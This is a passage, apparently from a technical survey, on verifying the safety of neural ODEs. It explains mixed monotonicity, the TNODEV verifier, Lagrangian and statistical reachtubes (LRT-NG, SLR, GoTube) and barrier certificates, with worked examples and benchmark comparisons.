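The first inequality holds because x and l have the same i-th coordinate, so replacing x by l in the first argument lowers only other coordinates. The second holds because replacing x by u raises the second argument. The trajectory is therefore moving upwards at least as fast as the face, and the same argument with the signs reversed applies to the upper faces. Coogan's proof also covers equal speeds, because the pair (x(t), x(t)) is a solution of the embedding system, which preserves the order between its solutions.

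A verifier can build g from bounds on the Jacobian. If ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ is never negative, gᵢ takes its j-th coordinate from x, and if it is never positive, from x̂. If the derivative lies between −p and q, with p and q both positive, either choice works with a linear correction: p(xⱼ − x̂ⱼ) if gᵢ uses xⱼ, or q(xⱼ − x̂ⱼ) if it uses x̂ⱼ. The correction offsets any slope of the wrong sign, but it also widens the box. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.3, if gᵢ uses xⱼ, the width in coordinate j can contribute to the growth of the width in coordinate i at a rate of 0.3 + 2 · 0.1 = 0.5, instead of 0.3.

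### The example as four equations

In the small example, the upper-right entry of the Jacobian is always positive and the lower-left entry always negative, so no correction is necessary. The embedding system is

dl₁/dt = −l₁ + 0.5 tanh(l₂)

dl₂/dt = −l₂ − 0.5 tanh(u₁)

du₁/dt = −u₁ + 0.5 tanh(u₂)

du₂/dt = −u₂ − 0.5 tanh(l₁),

with l = (0.6, −0.1) and u = (0.8, 0.1) at the start. Since tanh is less than 1, u₁ falls whenever it is above 0.5. It therefore never exceeds its initial value of 0.8, and no trajectory reaches 0.95. At time 2, the box runs from about 0.02 to 0.09 in x₁.

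Write w₁ and w₂ for the widths of the box. Subtracting the equations for l from those for u, and using the fact that tanh has slope at most 1, gives

dw₁/dt ≤ −w₁ + 0.5 w₂, dw₂/dt ≤ −w₂ + 0.5 w₁.

Both widths start at 0.2, so both stay below 0.2·exp(−0.5t). The actual distance between two trajectories shrinks faster. If their difference is (δ₁, δ₂), then

dδ₁/dt = −δ₁ + 0.5 p δ₂, dδ₂/dt = −δ₂ − 0.5 q δ₁

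for some slopes p and q between 0 and 1. The squared length D = δ₁² + δ₂² therefore changes at the rate −2D + (p − q)δ₁δ₂. This is at most −1.5D, so the ordinary distance √D shrinks at least as fast as exp(−0.75t).

The equations for the widths differ from those for the distances in one sign, and this difference introduces the wrapping effect. Near the origin, where tanh is almost linear, the true flow shrinks distances like exp(−t) while turning the set by half a radian per unit of time. Enclosing the turned set in an upright box adds some width at every instant. The width equations add each coordinate's uncertainty to the other's, whereas the opposite signs in the true flow let them partly cancel. By time 2, the box extends about 0.035 either side of its centre in each coordinate, compared with 0.02 for the zonotope in the previous section.

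The embedding system can also prove safety for all time without integration. By Coogan's condition, a box is forward invariant if every component of g(l, u) is at least zero and every component of g(u, l) is at most zero, because no face is then moving outwards. In the example, the box from −0.9 to 0.9 in both coordinates meets this condition, since each face moves inwards at a speed of 0.9 − 0.5 tanh(0.9), or about 0.54. The box contains the initial set and excludes every state with x₁ ≥ 0.95.

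### Following only the boundary

Propagating less of the initial set can reduce wrapping. The flow at a fixed time T is a homeomorphism, a continuous one-to-one map with a continuous inverse, because running the equation backwards from φ(T, x) returns to x. A homeomorphism between closed, bounded sets in n-dimensional space maps boundary to boundary and interior to interior. The boundary of the reachable set R(T) is therefore exactly the set of states that began on the boundary of X₀.

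Suppose a tool has proved that all these boundary states lie in a convex safe set S at time T. If some other reachable state p lay outside S, some ray from p would never meet S. The reachable set is bounded, so the ray would leave it at a boundary point outside S. But all the boundary points are in S, so every reachable state at time T lies in S.

The argument fails if the safe set has a hole. If the unsafe set is a small disc, a reachable set can cover the disc while its boundary stays outside it. Liang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis*, exclude such cases by requiring the safe set to be simply connected, meaning that any loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the set. In three or more dimensions, this requirement is too weak. A ball with a small hollow at its centre is simply connected, yet a reachable set could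 fill the hollow. The boxes in their experiments are convex, so they don't have this problem.

Their method passes the boundary of the initial set to any existing reachability tool and returns "safe" if the resulting enclosure lies in the safe set. They tested it with CORA's zonotopes on the nonlinear spiral over six units of time. Splitting the boundary into 16 pieces proved safety in 221 seconds. Splitting the whole initial square into 16 pieces was not enough, and the proof needed 49 pieces and 671 seconds. Both successful runs took just under 14 seconds per piece, so the time saved came entirely from using fewer pieces.

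That advantage may not carry over to higher dimensions. Cutting every side of an n-dimensional box into k parts gives kⁿ cells in the box and 2n·kⁿ⁻¹ on its boundary. The boundary has fewer cells only if k is greater than 2n. For the twelve-dimensional cartpole, even an uncut boundary has 24 faces, each needing its own computation. Liang and colleagues plotted tighter sets for the cartpole but reported no computation times.

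The argument applies to the ODE block of a GNODE but not to the ReLU layers around it, which can map different inputs to the same output. Liang and colleagues extend the method to GNODEs by finding parts of the input set's interior where the network is still one-to-one and leaving only those parts out of the computation.

### Measured cost and tightness

In *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE*, Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025) applied mixed monotonicity to neural ODEs in three ways. The single-step version solves the embedding system once over the whole horizon. The incremental version stops at intermediate times and restarts from the latest box. The boundary version runs once for each face of the initial box. They tested all three on the nonlinear spiral up to time 1 and on a five-dimensional fixed-point attractor up to time 2. In the table, times are in seconds and a lower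 looseness means a tighter set. For the attractor, looseness is measured over the first two coordinates.

| Method | Spiral: time | Spiral: looseness | Attractor: time | Attractor: looseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, whole set | 19.64 | 1.61 | 13.22 | 1.33 |
| CORA, boundary | 70.83 | 1.15 | 109.1 | 1.18 |
| NNV 2.0, whole set | 17.25 | 1.71 | 11.98 | 2.52 |
| Mixed monotonicity, single-step | 0.66 | 24.59 | 0.83 | 2.29 |
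| Mixed monotonicity, incremental | 63.13 | 24.59 | 25.41 | 2.29 |
| Mixed monotonicity, boundary | 2.84 | 12.05 | 7.06 | 2.29 |

The looseness figures are useful only for ranking the methods. Sayed and colleagues do not define them on their slides, and one of CORA's values for another pair of coordinates is 0.99. A sound enclosure can't be smaller than the true set, so the reference set must be an estimate. Their slides also report that the single-step method is 25 times faster than CORA and 6 times faster than NNV 2.0 on the spiral, but those ratios match the time of the boundary run. Using the single-step time from the table gives ratios of about 30 and 26.

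The incremental version took almost 100 times as long as the single-step version on the spiral and produced the same box. A solver that stops the embedding system and restarts it from its current state continues along the same solution, so only tighter Jacobian bounds over the shorter intervals could improve the result. On these two systems, those bounds made no visible difference.

Using the boundary halved the looseness on the spiral, which rotates, and had no effect on the attractor. The gain in the small example is modest. At time 2, the bounds from propagating the four edges separately extend about 0.031 either side of the centre in x₁, compared with 0.035 for the whole box.

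Sayed and colleagues also tried sampled-data mixed monotonicity, a variant that bounds the derivative of the flow with respect to the initial state rather than the Jacobian of f. In a single step, it roughly halved the looseness on the spiral, to 12.14, but raised it on the attractor, to 33.57.

### Splitting the initial box

Wrapping adds an error roughly proportional to the size of the box, so smaller boxes give tighter results. In the example, the reachable set at time 2 extends about 0.020 on either side of its centre in x₁, and propagating a single box gives 0.035. Splitting that box into four and propagating each part separately gives 0.028 overall, and splitting it into sixteen gives 0.024. Halving the excess over 0.020 therefore takes four times as many boxes in two dimensions, and 4,096 times as many in twelve if the tool halves every side.

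For general locally Lipschitz equations, Yap and a co-author at New York University present an algorithm that covers the set of final states with finitely many boxes, none of which extends more than ε beyond that set, for any chosen ε > 0. A variant covers only the set's boundary. A practical verifier must use fewer boxes, so it has to split only where the safety property requires it.

Researchers combined mixed monotonicity with splitting for neural network controllers before anyone did so for neural ODEs. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, used a network verifier to bound the controller's output and embedded the whole control loop in a larger system. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) uses the same framework and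 splits the initial set adaptively.

### How TNODEV reaches a verdict

TNODEV, which Sayed and colleagues released in June 2026, puts these parts together in a verifier for neural ODEs:

1. It simulates sample trajectories from the initial box. If one of them ends in violation of the property, the tool returns FALSIFIED along with that trajectory.
2. Otherwise it places the initial box in a queue. For each box in the queue, it computes an enclosure of the final states by mixed monotonicity.
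3. If the enclosure satisfies the property, the tool marks the box as safe. If not, it cuts the box in half along one coordinate and returns both halves to the queue. Several processor cores work on different boxes at once.
4. It returns SAFE when the queue is empty, and UNKNOWN if it reaches a limit on iterations or time first.

If the safe set is a box, the check compares bounds coordinate by coordinate. For a classifier, it tests whether the enclosure avoids every region where another label has or ties for the highest score.

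A SAFE verdict relies on the exact solution of the embedding system, which TNODEV approximates with an ordinary numerical solver. The tool is also incomplete. It simulates sample trajectories only once, at the start, so if they miss a small group of unsafe initial states, it keeps splitting the boxes around those states until the budget runs out and then returns UNKNOWN.

The property concerns only the state at the final time, but the adaptive cruise controller benchmark requires a safe distance throughout five seconds. Sayed and colleagues say they evaluated this requirement over the whole horizon but do not explain how the tool checks the time between control steps.

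### Which coordinate to cut

TNODEV offers three rules for choosing the coordinate. The naive rule cuts the widest side of the box. The second rule, MSIR (most-sensitive-input-radius), weighs each side by the strongest influence of its coordinate on the vector field. It cuts the coordinate i with the largest value of

sᵢ = rᵢ · maxₖ |Jₖᵢ|,

where rᵢ is half the width of side i and |Jₖᵢ| is the largest absolute value that the Jacobian bounds allow for that entry. This requires one extra pass of interval arithmetic through the network's derivatives, which costs little compared with a reachability computation.

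ING (interval-norm-gradient) shifts the centre of the box slightly along each coordinate in turn, recomputes the enclosure each time, and cuts the box along the coordinate whose shift changes the enclosure's total width most. Each cut needs n additional reachability computations, one per coordinate.

Sayed and colleagues ran each rule on six systems, with limits of 5,000 iterations and two hours. The entries below give the number of boxes examined and the total time. All runs ended in SAFE except those marked "unknown".

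| System | States | Naive | MSIR | ING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spiral | 2 | 31; 6.8 s | 29; 6.5 s | unknown; 13 min |
| Nonlinear spiral | 2 | 5; 15.6 s | 3; 10.8 s | 11; 47.0 s |
| Fixed-point attractor | 5 | 17; 53.8 s | 9; 34.5 s | 3; 53.8 s |
| Cruise control, linear | 8 | 15; 4.8 min | 7; 2.7 min | unknown; 120 min |
| Cruise control, nonlinear | 8 | 41; 20.0 min | 37; 29.6 min | unknown; 120 min |
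| Cartpole | 12 | 2,037; 2.7 min | 63; 56 s | unknown; 54 min |

Fourteen of the 18 runs ended in a proof. All four failures used ING, so the other two rules proved every system safe. No run returned FALSIFIED, so these figures do not measure how well the initial sampling finds violations.

The choice of which coordinate to split made a large difference on the cartpole. The naive rule ended with 1,019 safe boxes, almost as many as ten rounds of halving would produce, while MSIR needed only 32, the number produced by five rounds. On the nonlinear cruise controller, MSIR examined slightly fewer boxes than the naive rule but took about 50% longer.

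Sayed and colleagues attribute ING's failures to its extra computations and to poor local estimates. Its failure on the linear spiral can be explained more simply. For a linear equation, the width of the final box depends on the width of the initial box, not on its centre. The differences that ING measures are therefore all zero apart from rounding, and give no real information about where to cut. After 5,000 iterations on a problem that the other rules solved in about 30, ING had verified 242 boxes and still hadn't finished.

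The authors chose some of these tasks so that verification would require splitting. They defined the safe sets for the two spirals themselves, and they widened the range of initial speeds in the cruise-control benchmark because the original ranges passed without splitting. The cartpole's initial box extends only 0.0001 either side of its centre in each coordinate. The results show that splitting can make a loose enclosure tight enough to verify safety in up to twelve dimensions, at least for small initial sets.

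### Speed, tightness and the reachtube from CORA

Sayed and colleagues also compared single enclosures from TNODEV, NNV 2.0 and CORA, without splitting. They measured size by the geometric mean width, the n-th root of the enclosure's volume. On the nonlinear spiral, TNODEV took 0.30 seconds and produced a width of 2.031, compared with 4.20 seconds and 0.507 for NNV 2.0, and 24.99 seconds and 0.467 for CORA. TNODEV was 83 times faster than CORA, but its enclosure was more than four times as wide, or about 19 times the area in two dimensions.

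On the fixed-point attractor, TNODEV took 0.32 seconds and gave a width of 0.030, NNV 2.0 took 2.16 seconds and gave 0.040, and CORA took 12.34 seconds and gave 0.022. TNODEV was faster than NNV 2.0 and its box was smaller, but the star set that NNV 2.0 computes may be much smaller than the 0.040 suggests. Computing the volume of a star set takes a lot of work, so the comparison uses the volume of the smallest box around it.

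It is also unclear whether the speed figures include CORA's part in the computation. TNODEV needs Jacobian bounds that hold along every trajectory, and it gets them by having CORA enclose the whole reachtube. Sayed and colleagues count one TNODEV computation as one bounding of the Jacobian, one matrix assembly and one solution of the embedding system. They do not list the CORA run, although CORA was the slowest of the three tools in the comparison. In the full verification runs on the same two systems, the naive and MSIR rules took between 3 and 4 seconds per box, about ten times the figure for a single enclosure. Computing the reachtube could account for the difference, but the loop has other overheads, and the paper gives no breakdown.

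The soundness argument has another gap. Coogan's theorem holds only while both corners of the box stay in the region where the Jacobian bounds are valid. CORA's reachtube contains all the true trajectories, but the box from the embedding system is wider and may extend beyond the tube. TNODEV's published algorithm does not check for this. One remedy would be the guess-and-check test that zonotope methods use for their error bounds. Another would be to use bounds that hold everywhere, which are easy to obtain for tanh networks because the slope of tanh always lies between 0 and 1. Such bounds would be looser, but they would make the call to CORA unnecessary.

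### Intervals on the digit classifiers

Sayed and colleagues tested image classification on two of the convolutional networks that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues had verified with star sets. The networks' linear ODE blocks have 676 and 1,690 states. The test allowed every pixel of an image to change by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 255. On the smaller network, NNV 2.0 proved robustness for 49 of 50 images and TNODEV for 29. On the larger network, NNV 2.0 proved it for all 50 and TNODEV for 30.

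Mixed monotonicity verified no images within the iteration and time limits when applied to the ODE blocks. It succeeded on some individual images when only one pixel could change, and took about 26 minutes for each. The authors therefore computed the blocks' affine map, x ↦ Mx + c, with a matrix exponential and enclosed the result in a box. NNV 2.0 handled the layers before and after the block in both pipelines, and neither tool split the input, so the comparison did not test mixed monotonicity or splitting.

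The box is the smallest that contains the image of the input box under the map, so the range of each output coordinate is as tight as possible. But the box loses the relation between coordinates. For example, if a and b both lie between −1 and 1 and a block outputs a + b and a − b, each output lies between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, the true result is 2a, which also lies between −2 and 2, but a tool that tracks only the two ranges has to allow anything from −4 to 4. A star set keeps track of a and b, so it gives the correct range. In the classifiers, the final layer combines hundreds of coordinates into each score, so a box can lose many such cancellations.

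TNODEV can convert the star set in front of the ODE block into a box in two ways. The tight version solves linear programs to find the exact range of each coordinate, and the fast version ignores the star's constraints. Both verified the same number of images, so Sayed and colleagues conclude that the loss arises entirely in the ODE block. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because both versions discard the relations between coordinates before the block begins. It shows only that tighter ranges for the individual coordinates did not help verify more images.

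The fast version took 2.20 seconds per image on the smaller network and 0.83 on the larger, compared with 10.83 and 166.4 for NNV 2.0. The tight version took 22.97 and 35.87 seconds, so on the smaller network it was slower than NNV 2.0 and proved fewer images robust. When the allowed change doubled to 1, TNODEV proved one image in 50 robust on each network, while Manzanas Lopez and colleagues reported 49 and 50 for the same change. Sayed and colleagues recommend star sets for larger perturbations of these classifiers and suggest adding zonotopes or polynomial zonotopes to TNODEV for linear blocks.

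## Reachtubes with statistical guarantees

Zonotope and interval methods start each time step from the previous step's enclosure, so they also propagate any unreachable states in it. Lagrangian methods follow the trajectory from the centre of the initial ball and bound how far other trajectories from the ball can stray from it. They compute each bound from the initial ball rather than the previous enclosure, so an overestimate at time 1 need not enlarge the result at time 2.

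In the small example, a ball of radius 0.1·√2, or about 0.141, around (0.7, 0) contains the initial box. As the previous section showed, the distance between any two trajectories shrinks at least as fast as exp(−0.75t). At time 2, all trajectories from the ball therefore lie within 0.141·exp(−1.5), or about 0.032, of the centre's trajectory. That trajectory is then near (0.05, −0.08), so x₁ is below 0.09 for every trajectory from the ball.

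The same contraction rate proves safety for all time. The origin is a stationary point, so the centre's distance from it is at most 0.7·exp(−0.75t), and x₁ never exceeds 0.7 + 0.141 = 0.841 on any trajectory from the ball. Most networks have no such rate, so a tool has to compute how much the flow stretches the ball.

### The stretching factor

Let F(t, x) be the matrix of partial derivatives of the flow φ(t, x) with respect to the initial state x. It describes how a small change in the starting point affects the state at time t, and it solves the variational equation

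dF/dt = J(φ(t, x)) F, F(0, x) = I,

where J is the Jacobian of f and I the identity matrix. If Λ is an upper bound on the norm of F(t, x) over the initial ball, the mean value inequality gives

‖φ(t, x) − φ(t, x₀)‖ ≤ Λ δ₀

for a ball with centre x₀ and radius δ₀. Cyranka, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Lagrangian Reachability*, introduced a tool called LRT that bounds this stretching factor Λ and returns a ball for each time. In the example, the contraction rate gives Λ ≤ 0.223 at time 2. Solving the variational equation numerically along the centre's trajectory gives about 0.14, so the true radius is closer to 0.020 than to 0.032.

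*Lagrangian Reachtubes* presents the successor, LRT-NG, which is also deterministic. LRT-NG bounds F with interval arithmetic and encloses the states in an ellipsoid, whose shape comes from applying F at the centre to the initial ball. If the whole ball stretched as it does at the centre, no other axes would give a smaller volume. In the example, the diagonal entries of the Jacobian sum to −2 everywhere, so the flow shrinks areas by a factor of exp(−4) by time 2. The circle of radius 0.032 has exp(−3) times the initial area, or about 2.7 times the area of the best ellipse.

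The tool cannot compute the centre's trajectory exactly either. At each step it encloses the next centre in a small box, continues from the box's midpoint, and adds the resulting error σ to the radius, which becomes Λδ₀ + σ. This σ includes errors carried over from earlier steps, which the tool tracks by stretching only a tiny region around the centre.

LRT-NG still accumulates some error. To bound F, it computes the range of the Jacobian over its own enclosure of the current states. A loose enclosure widens this range, which raises Λ and loosens the next enclosure. The tool limits this effect by intersecting the ellipsoid with an ordinary ball. *Robustness Analysis of Continuous-Depth Neural Networks* (Neubauer, 2023) still lists LRT-NG among the methods that suffer from the wrapping effect. Neubauer, née Gruenbacher, was first author on the papers on LRT-NG and the two statistical methods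 that followed it.

*Lagrangian Reachtubes* compares LRT-NG with Flow* and CAPD, a library for rigorous numerical integration, on nine systems. The table shows the average reachtube volume for five of these systems, at the best setting tested for each tool.

| System | States | Time horizon | Initial radius | LRT-NG | Flow* | CAPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car | 3 | 15 | 0.01 | 0.131 | 0.045 | 0.118 |
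| Robot arm | 4 | 40 | 0.005 | 7.9·10⁻¹¹ | 8.7·10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1·10⁻⁹ |
| Quadcopter | 17 | 2 | 0.005 | 9.3·10⁻⁵⁶ | 9.7·10⁻²⁵ | 1.7·10⁻³¹ |
| Cartpole, neural ODE controller | 12 | 1 | 0.0001 | 3.9·10⁻²⁷ | failed | failed |
| Cartpole, LTC controller | 12 | 0.35 | 0.0001 | 4.5·10⁻³³ | failed | failed |

An LTC, or liquid time-constant network, is another network defined by a differential equation. Volumes in many dimensions exaggerate differences and can make sets seem smaller than they are. On the quadcopter, LRT-NG's advantage over CAPD is a factor of about 27 in each dimension. A volume of 3.9·10⁻²⁷ is that of a twelve-dimensional ball of radius 0.006, sixty times the initial radius.

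On the cartpole with a neural ODE controller, LRT-NG reached time 1, while neither competitor got past 0.135. On the LTC version, the paper's text reports success up to time 0.57, but the results table stops at 0.35. CAPD ran much faster, however, and on a heart-cell model with an initial radius of 0.001, LRT-NG's tube was the first to blow up. The LRT-NG paper concludes that deterministic methods still struggle with stiff, high-dimensional systems over long horizons, and suggests trying statistical ones.

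### Sampling the surface of the ball

Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability (SLR) formulates the radius at each time as an optimisation problem. Let d(x) be the distance at time t between the trajectory from x and the trajectory from the initial ball's centre. The smallest valid radius is the maximum m* of d over the initial ball. Because the flow maps boundary to boundary, the maximum occurs on the ball's surface, so SLR searches only there.

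The user chooses a tolerance μ > 1 and a permitted failure probability γ. (The papers call γ the "confidence level", but the confidence is 1 − γ.) For each listed time, the algorithm of Gruenbacher and colleagues repeats these steps:

1. Draw a starting point x uniformly from the surface and integrate its trajectory.
2. If no earlier sample covers x, use gradients to search nearby for a starting point with a larger final distance. Keep the largest distance found so far, m̄.
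3. Place a cap around x with radius r = (μm̄ − d(x))/λ, where λ is an upper bound on the stretching within the cap.
4. Compute the probability that at least one cap contains the worst starting point. Stop when it reaches 1 − γ.

The bound λ accounts for starting points between the samples. Moving the starting point by at most r changes the final distance by at most λr, so every trajectory from the cap ends within μm̄ of the end of the centre's trajectory. If some cap contains the worst starting point, then m* ≤ μm̄, and the ball of radius μm̄ contains every reachable state at that time.

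SLR obtains λ by solving the variational equation in interval arithmetic, as LRT-NG does, so this bound is proved. But the interval error affects only the size of the caps, and therefore the number of samples, and does not carry over into the next ball. Gruenbacher and colleagues also compute the gradients alongside each trajectory, which avoids a second, backward integration and, by their estimate, halves the work.

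If every cap covers at least a share p of the surface, the caps around N independent samples all miss the worst starting point with probability at most (1 − p)^N. Taking N = ln γ / ln(1 − p) samples is therefore enough to keep this probability to γ. In the example at time 2, the distances d(x) on the initial circle range from about 0.018 to 0.020. With μ = 1.1 and λ = 0.223, each cap has a radius of at least 0.1·0.018/0.223, or about 0.008, and covers at least 1.8 per cent of the circle. About 250 samples then give 99 per cent confidence in a radius of at most 0.022, compared with the proved bound of 0.032.

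Caps around 56 evenly spaced points would cover the whole circle here, which would make random sampling unnecessary and turn the statistical guarantee into a proof. But in twelve dimensions, with the same ratio of cap radius to ball radius, the formula from the SLR paper gives roughly 2·10¹⁵ samples. Gruenbacher and colleagues acknowledge that the running time grows exponentially with the dimension, though only logarithmically as γ falls.

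The paper's stopping rule needs a correction. It calculates the probability from the caps' observed radii as if each radius were fixed before its sample was drawn, but the radius depends on the sample. Points near the worst starting point have large distances d(x) and therefore small caps. Wide caps elsewhere on the surface can raise the calculated probability without making a cap more likely to reach the worst point. The paper's theorem on the number of samples avoids this problem by using a lower bound on all the radii, as does the calculation for the example. Separately, the published pseudocode returns the radius m̄, but the guarantee applies to μm̄, which the paper uses elsewhere.

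The SLR paper claims that its approach scales to large, real-life neural ODEs but contains no experiments, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call it a "theoretical inquiry". The first implementation contradicted the scaling claim. Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues (2022) report in *GoTube* that SLR's running time blew up on low-dimensional systems such as the Dubins car, a three-state model of a car on a plane, even after they fixed problems with sampling and vanishing gradients.

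### GoTube

They attributed the heavy computation to the interval bounds for λ, the gradient searches and the large number of trajectories. GoTube drops the interval bounds and gradient searches, and computes the trajectories in parallel on graphics processors. It draws thousands of starting points at once and continues the same trajectories from one listed time to the next, adding points when the confidence is too low. At each time it compares the trajectories with the centre's, so the radius depends on the sampled trajectories, not on the previous radius.

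For each sample x, GoTube solves the variational equation numerically to find the local stretching factor λₓ = ‖F(t, x)‖. That number applies only at x, and the cap needs a bound on the stretching at its other points. GoTube therefore looks at pairs of samples and calculates how quickly the stretching factor changes between them:

|λₓ − λ_y| / ‖x − y‖.

From the distribution of these ratios it takes a high quantile, Δ, as a statistical bound on the rate of change. Within distance r of x, the stretching is then at most λₓ + Δr, and the cap's radius is the positive solution of

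λₓ r + Δ r² = μm̄ − d(x).

In the example, λₓ is about 0.14 for every sample, so caps based on it are roughly 1.6 times as wide as those based on the proved bound of 0.223. GoTube would therefore need fewer samples than SLR, but it would rely on an estimate instead of a proved bound.

The estimate can fail when trajectories from a small part of the ball behave very differently from the rest. Suppose most trajectories turn left at an obstacle, while those from a thin sliver of the initial ball turn right. If no sample falls in or near the sliver, all the measured ratios are small, so the caps are large and GoTube reports high confidence in a tube that misses the right turn. An interval bound over the region would include the sliver and make the caps smaller.

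GoTube's theorem accounts for sampling error in Δ by splitting the confidence between two steps. It takes a statistical lower bound on the distribution of the ratios and then a quantile of that bound, each at level √(1 − γ), which together give 1 − γ. The implication for the worst point is less clear. Under the theorem, any given point y in a cap satisfies d(y) ≤ μm̄ with probability at least 1 − γ, which is a weaker guarantee than all points in the cap satisfying the bound at once.

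The target of the guarantee also changed between versions. The preprint of *GoTube* (Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) defines m* as the maximum over the whole initial ball, while the conference version defines it as the maximum over a finite set of points. The change makes no difference if a single bound holds for finite sets of every size, because d is continuous and ever denser sets approach the whole ball. This argument fails if the confidence falls as the number of points grows.

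The main demonstration in the GoTube paper uses the Dubins car, whose trajectories are chaotic. The tubes from LRT-NG, Flow* and CAPD exploded at about 20 seconds, while GoTube's stayed tight beyond 40 seconds. GoTube's run used 20,000 samples, a confidence of 99 per cent and a tolerance of 1.1, and took one hour. In Neubauer's illustration of the same system, LRT-NG's tube overlaps an unsafe box that none of the sampled trajectories enters, a false alarm that GoTube's tube avoids. On a cartpole controlled by a continuous-time recurrent network, LRT-NG and GoTube produced tubes, but Flow* and CAPD failed.

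Gruenbacher and colleagues claim that GoTube is also faster than the leading tools. In the benchmarks of Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, however, GoTube was the slowest tool on every model where it finished. The two comparisons used different competitors and settings. Together, they support the claim about long horizons better than the claim about speed.

### What the confidence level means

SLR and GoTube aim to guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ over the algorithm's random samples, the tube contains the trajectories from all initial states. Neubauer stresses that only the algorithm is random, not the system. Any particular tube either contains all the trajectories or does not, but if a user ran the algorithm many times with γ = 0.01, at most about one run in a hundred would return a tube that some trajectory leaves.

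SLR's confidence level is the probability that the tube contains every trajectory, not the fraction of trajectories it contains. A guarantee about the fraction needs far fewer samples. Suppose we fix a tube and then test it on 459 random initial states. If all 459 trajectories stay inside, we can be 99 per cent confident that at least 99 per cent of initial states are safe, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. This test needs no Lipschitz constant, and 459 samples suffice in any dimension. But it allows a small group of unsafe initial states, which an adversary could find or the system could start in by chance. SLR needs so many more samples because it tries to rule out even the smallest such group.

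The probability also applies to one listed time rather than the whole tube, and both algorithms stop sampling when the confidence for the current time reaches 1 − γ. Gruenbacher and colleagues say that the guarantee for SLR extends to the whole tube because the tube is a series of such sets, but the failure probabilities can add up. An example command in their published GoTube code covers one unit of time in steps of 0.02 with γ = 0.05. Over 50 steps, the sum of the failure probabilities can reach 2.5, which gives no guarantee for the whole tube. If SLR used these settings, drew fresh samples at each step and only just reached its target each time, all 50 balls would be correct with a probability of 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. GoTube reuses its trajectories, so its failures probably coincide more often, but the theorem does not account for this.

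Dividing γ by the number of steps restores the guarantee for all listed times together. Under SLR's formula, lowering γ from 0.05 to 0.001 multiplies the number of samples by only about 2.3.

### The premises behind the number

All three Lagrangian methods assume that f is Lipschitz and that every trajectory exists up to the time horizon. They differ in what they prove and in what else they assume without proof.

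| | LRT-NG | SLR | GoTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | Interval enclosure of the centre | Ordinary numerical solver | Ordinary numerical solver |
| Stretching between starting points | Proved by interval arithmetic | Proved by interval arithmetic | Estimated from samples |
| Intended guarantee at a listed time | Certain | Probability at least 1 − γ | Probability at least 1 − γ |
| Published tests on neural controllers | Yes | None | Yes |

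The statistical methods also assume that the samples are independent and uniform on the surface, which a good random number generator provides to a close approximation. Numerical solver error is a greater concern, because SLR and GoTube treat the computed distances as exact and the tolerance μ in their theorems includes no allowance for it. The error stays negligible on a strongly contracting system such as the small example. Over 40 seconds of chaotic motion, however, it grows as fast as a small difference between two starting points, so a user would have to check separately that the solver is accurate enough.

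All three tubes give sets only at listed times, so a proof for a whole interval still has to cover the times in between.

### Is 99 per cent enough?

Sayed and colleagues argue that such guarantees do not suit safety-critical systems, where "any non-zero probability of missing an unsafe behavior is unacceptable". They consider probabilistic tubes more appropriate for runtime monitoring and statistical assurance. Their 2026 comparison of tools for neural ODEs lists only SLR and GoTube as probabilistic, so the objection is aimed at these two.

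Neubauer's thesis offers a partial reply. It describes a weaker assurance as the trade-off for tighter tubes that scale to larger systems, and notes that deterministic tools could verify systems with neural controllers only over extremely short horizons. Where those tools return nothing useful, the alternative to a statistical guarantee is plain simulation rather than a proof.

Raising SLR's confidence from 99 per cent to 99.9999 per cent only triples the number of samples, from about 250 to 750 in the small example. At that level, a bug in the verifier or a fault in the machine running it may well be a greater risk than the remaining statistical error. Deterministic tools have such gaps too, since TNODEV, for example, relies on an ordinary numerical solver.

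This reply works for SLR with a corrected stopping rule, because a smaller γ then lowers the chance of failure. It works less well for GoTube, the method that people can run in practice. If a region of the initial ball is too thin for the samples to detect, a user who asks for 99.9999 per cent confidence gets more samples but can't tell whether they are enough. A proved bound on how fast the stretching factor changes would solve this problem, but obtaining one requires bounding the second derivatives of the flow over the whole ball, which brings back the interval computations that GoTube was designed to avoid.

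## Barrier certificates for neural ODEs

Most of the proofs so far follow trajectories forward in time up to a chosen horizon. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that can prove safety without computing trajectories. B is at most zero on the initial set and positive on the unsafe set. If B can't rise through zero along any trajectory, no trajectory from the initial set ever reaches the unsafe set.

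### The three conditions

When the state moves with velocity f(x), the chain rule gives the rate at which B changes:

Ḃ(x) = ∇B(x) · f(x) = (∂B/∂x₁) f₁(x) + … + (∂B/∂xₙ) fₙ(x).

This rate is the Lie derivative of B along f. Computing it at a state takes only f and the gradient of B, not a solution of the differential equation. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, require a continuously differentiable B with three properties:

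1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in the initial set X₀.
2. B(x) > 0 for every x in the unsafe set U.
3. Ḃ(x) < 0 for every x with B(x) = 0.

To see why these conditions prove safety, suppose that a trajectory x(t) starts in X₀ and reaches U at time t₁. Let b(t) = B(x(t)), so that b(0) ≤ 0 and b(t₁) > 0. Since b is continuous, there is a last time s before t₁ with b(s) = 0, and b is positive from then until t₁. The quotient (b(s + h) − b(s))/h is therefore positive for every small h > 0, so its limit, the derivative of b at s, is at least zero. But this derivative is Ḃ at a state where B = 0, and condition 3 requires this derivative to be negative, so no trajectory from X₀ can reach U.

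The same argument shows that the set where B ≤ 0 is forward invariant. The proof uses the values of f but not its derivatives, so the vector field can include ReLU neurons. NNVODE's zonotope analysis, by contrast, needs smooth activations inside a nonlinear ODE block.

In practice, a verifier checks condition 3 only on a bounded domain. The proof then covers a trajectory only while it stays in the domain, because a trajectory that left could come back at a point where B is positive. A trajectory that starts where B ≤ 0 can't leave if B is positive everywhere on the domain's boundary, since it would have to cross the zero level first.

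### Why the inequality has to be strict

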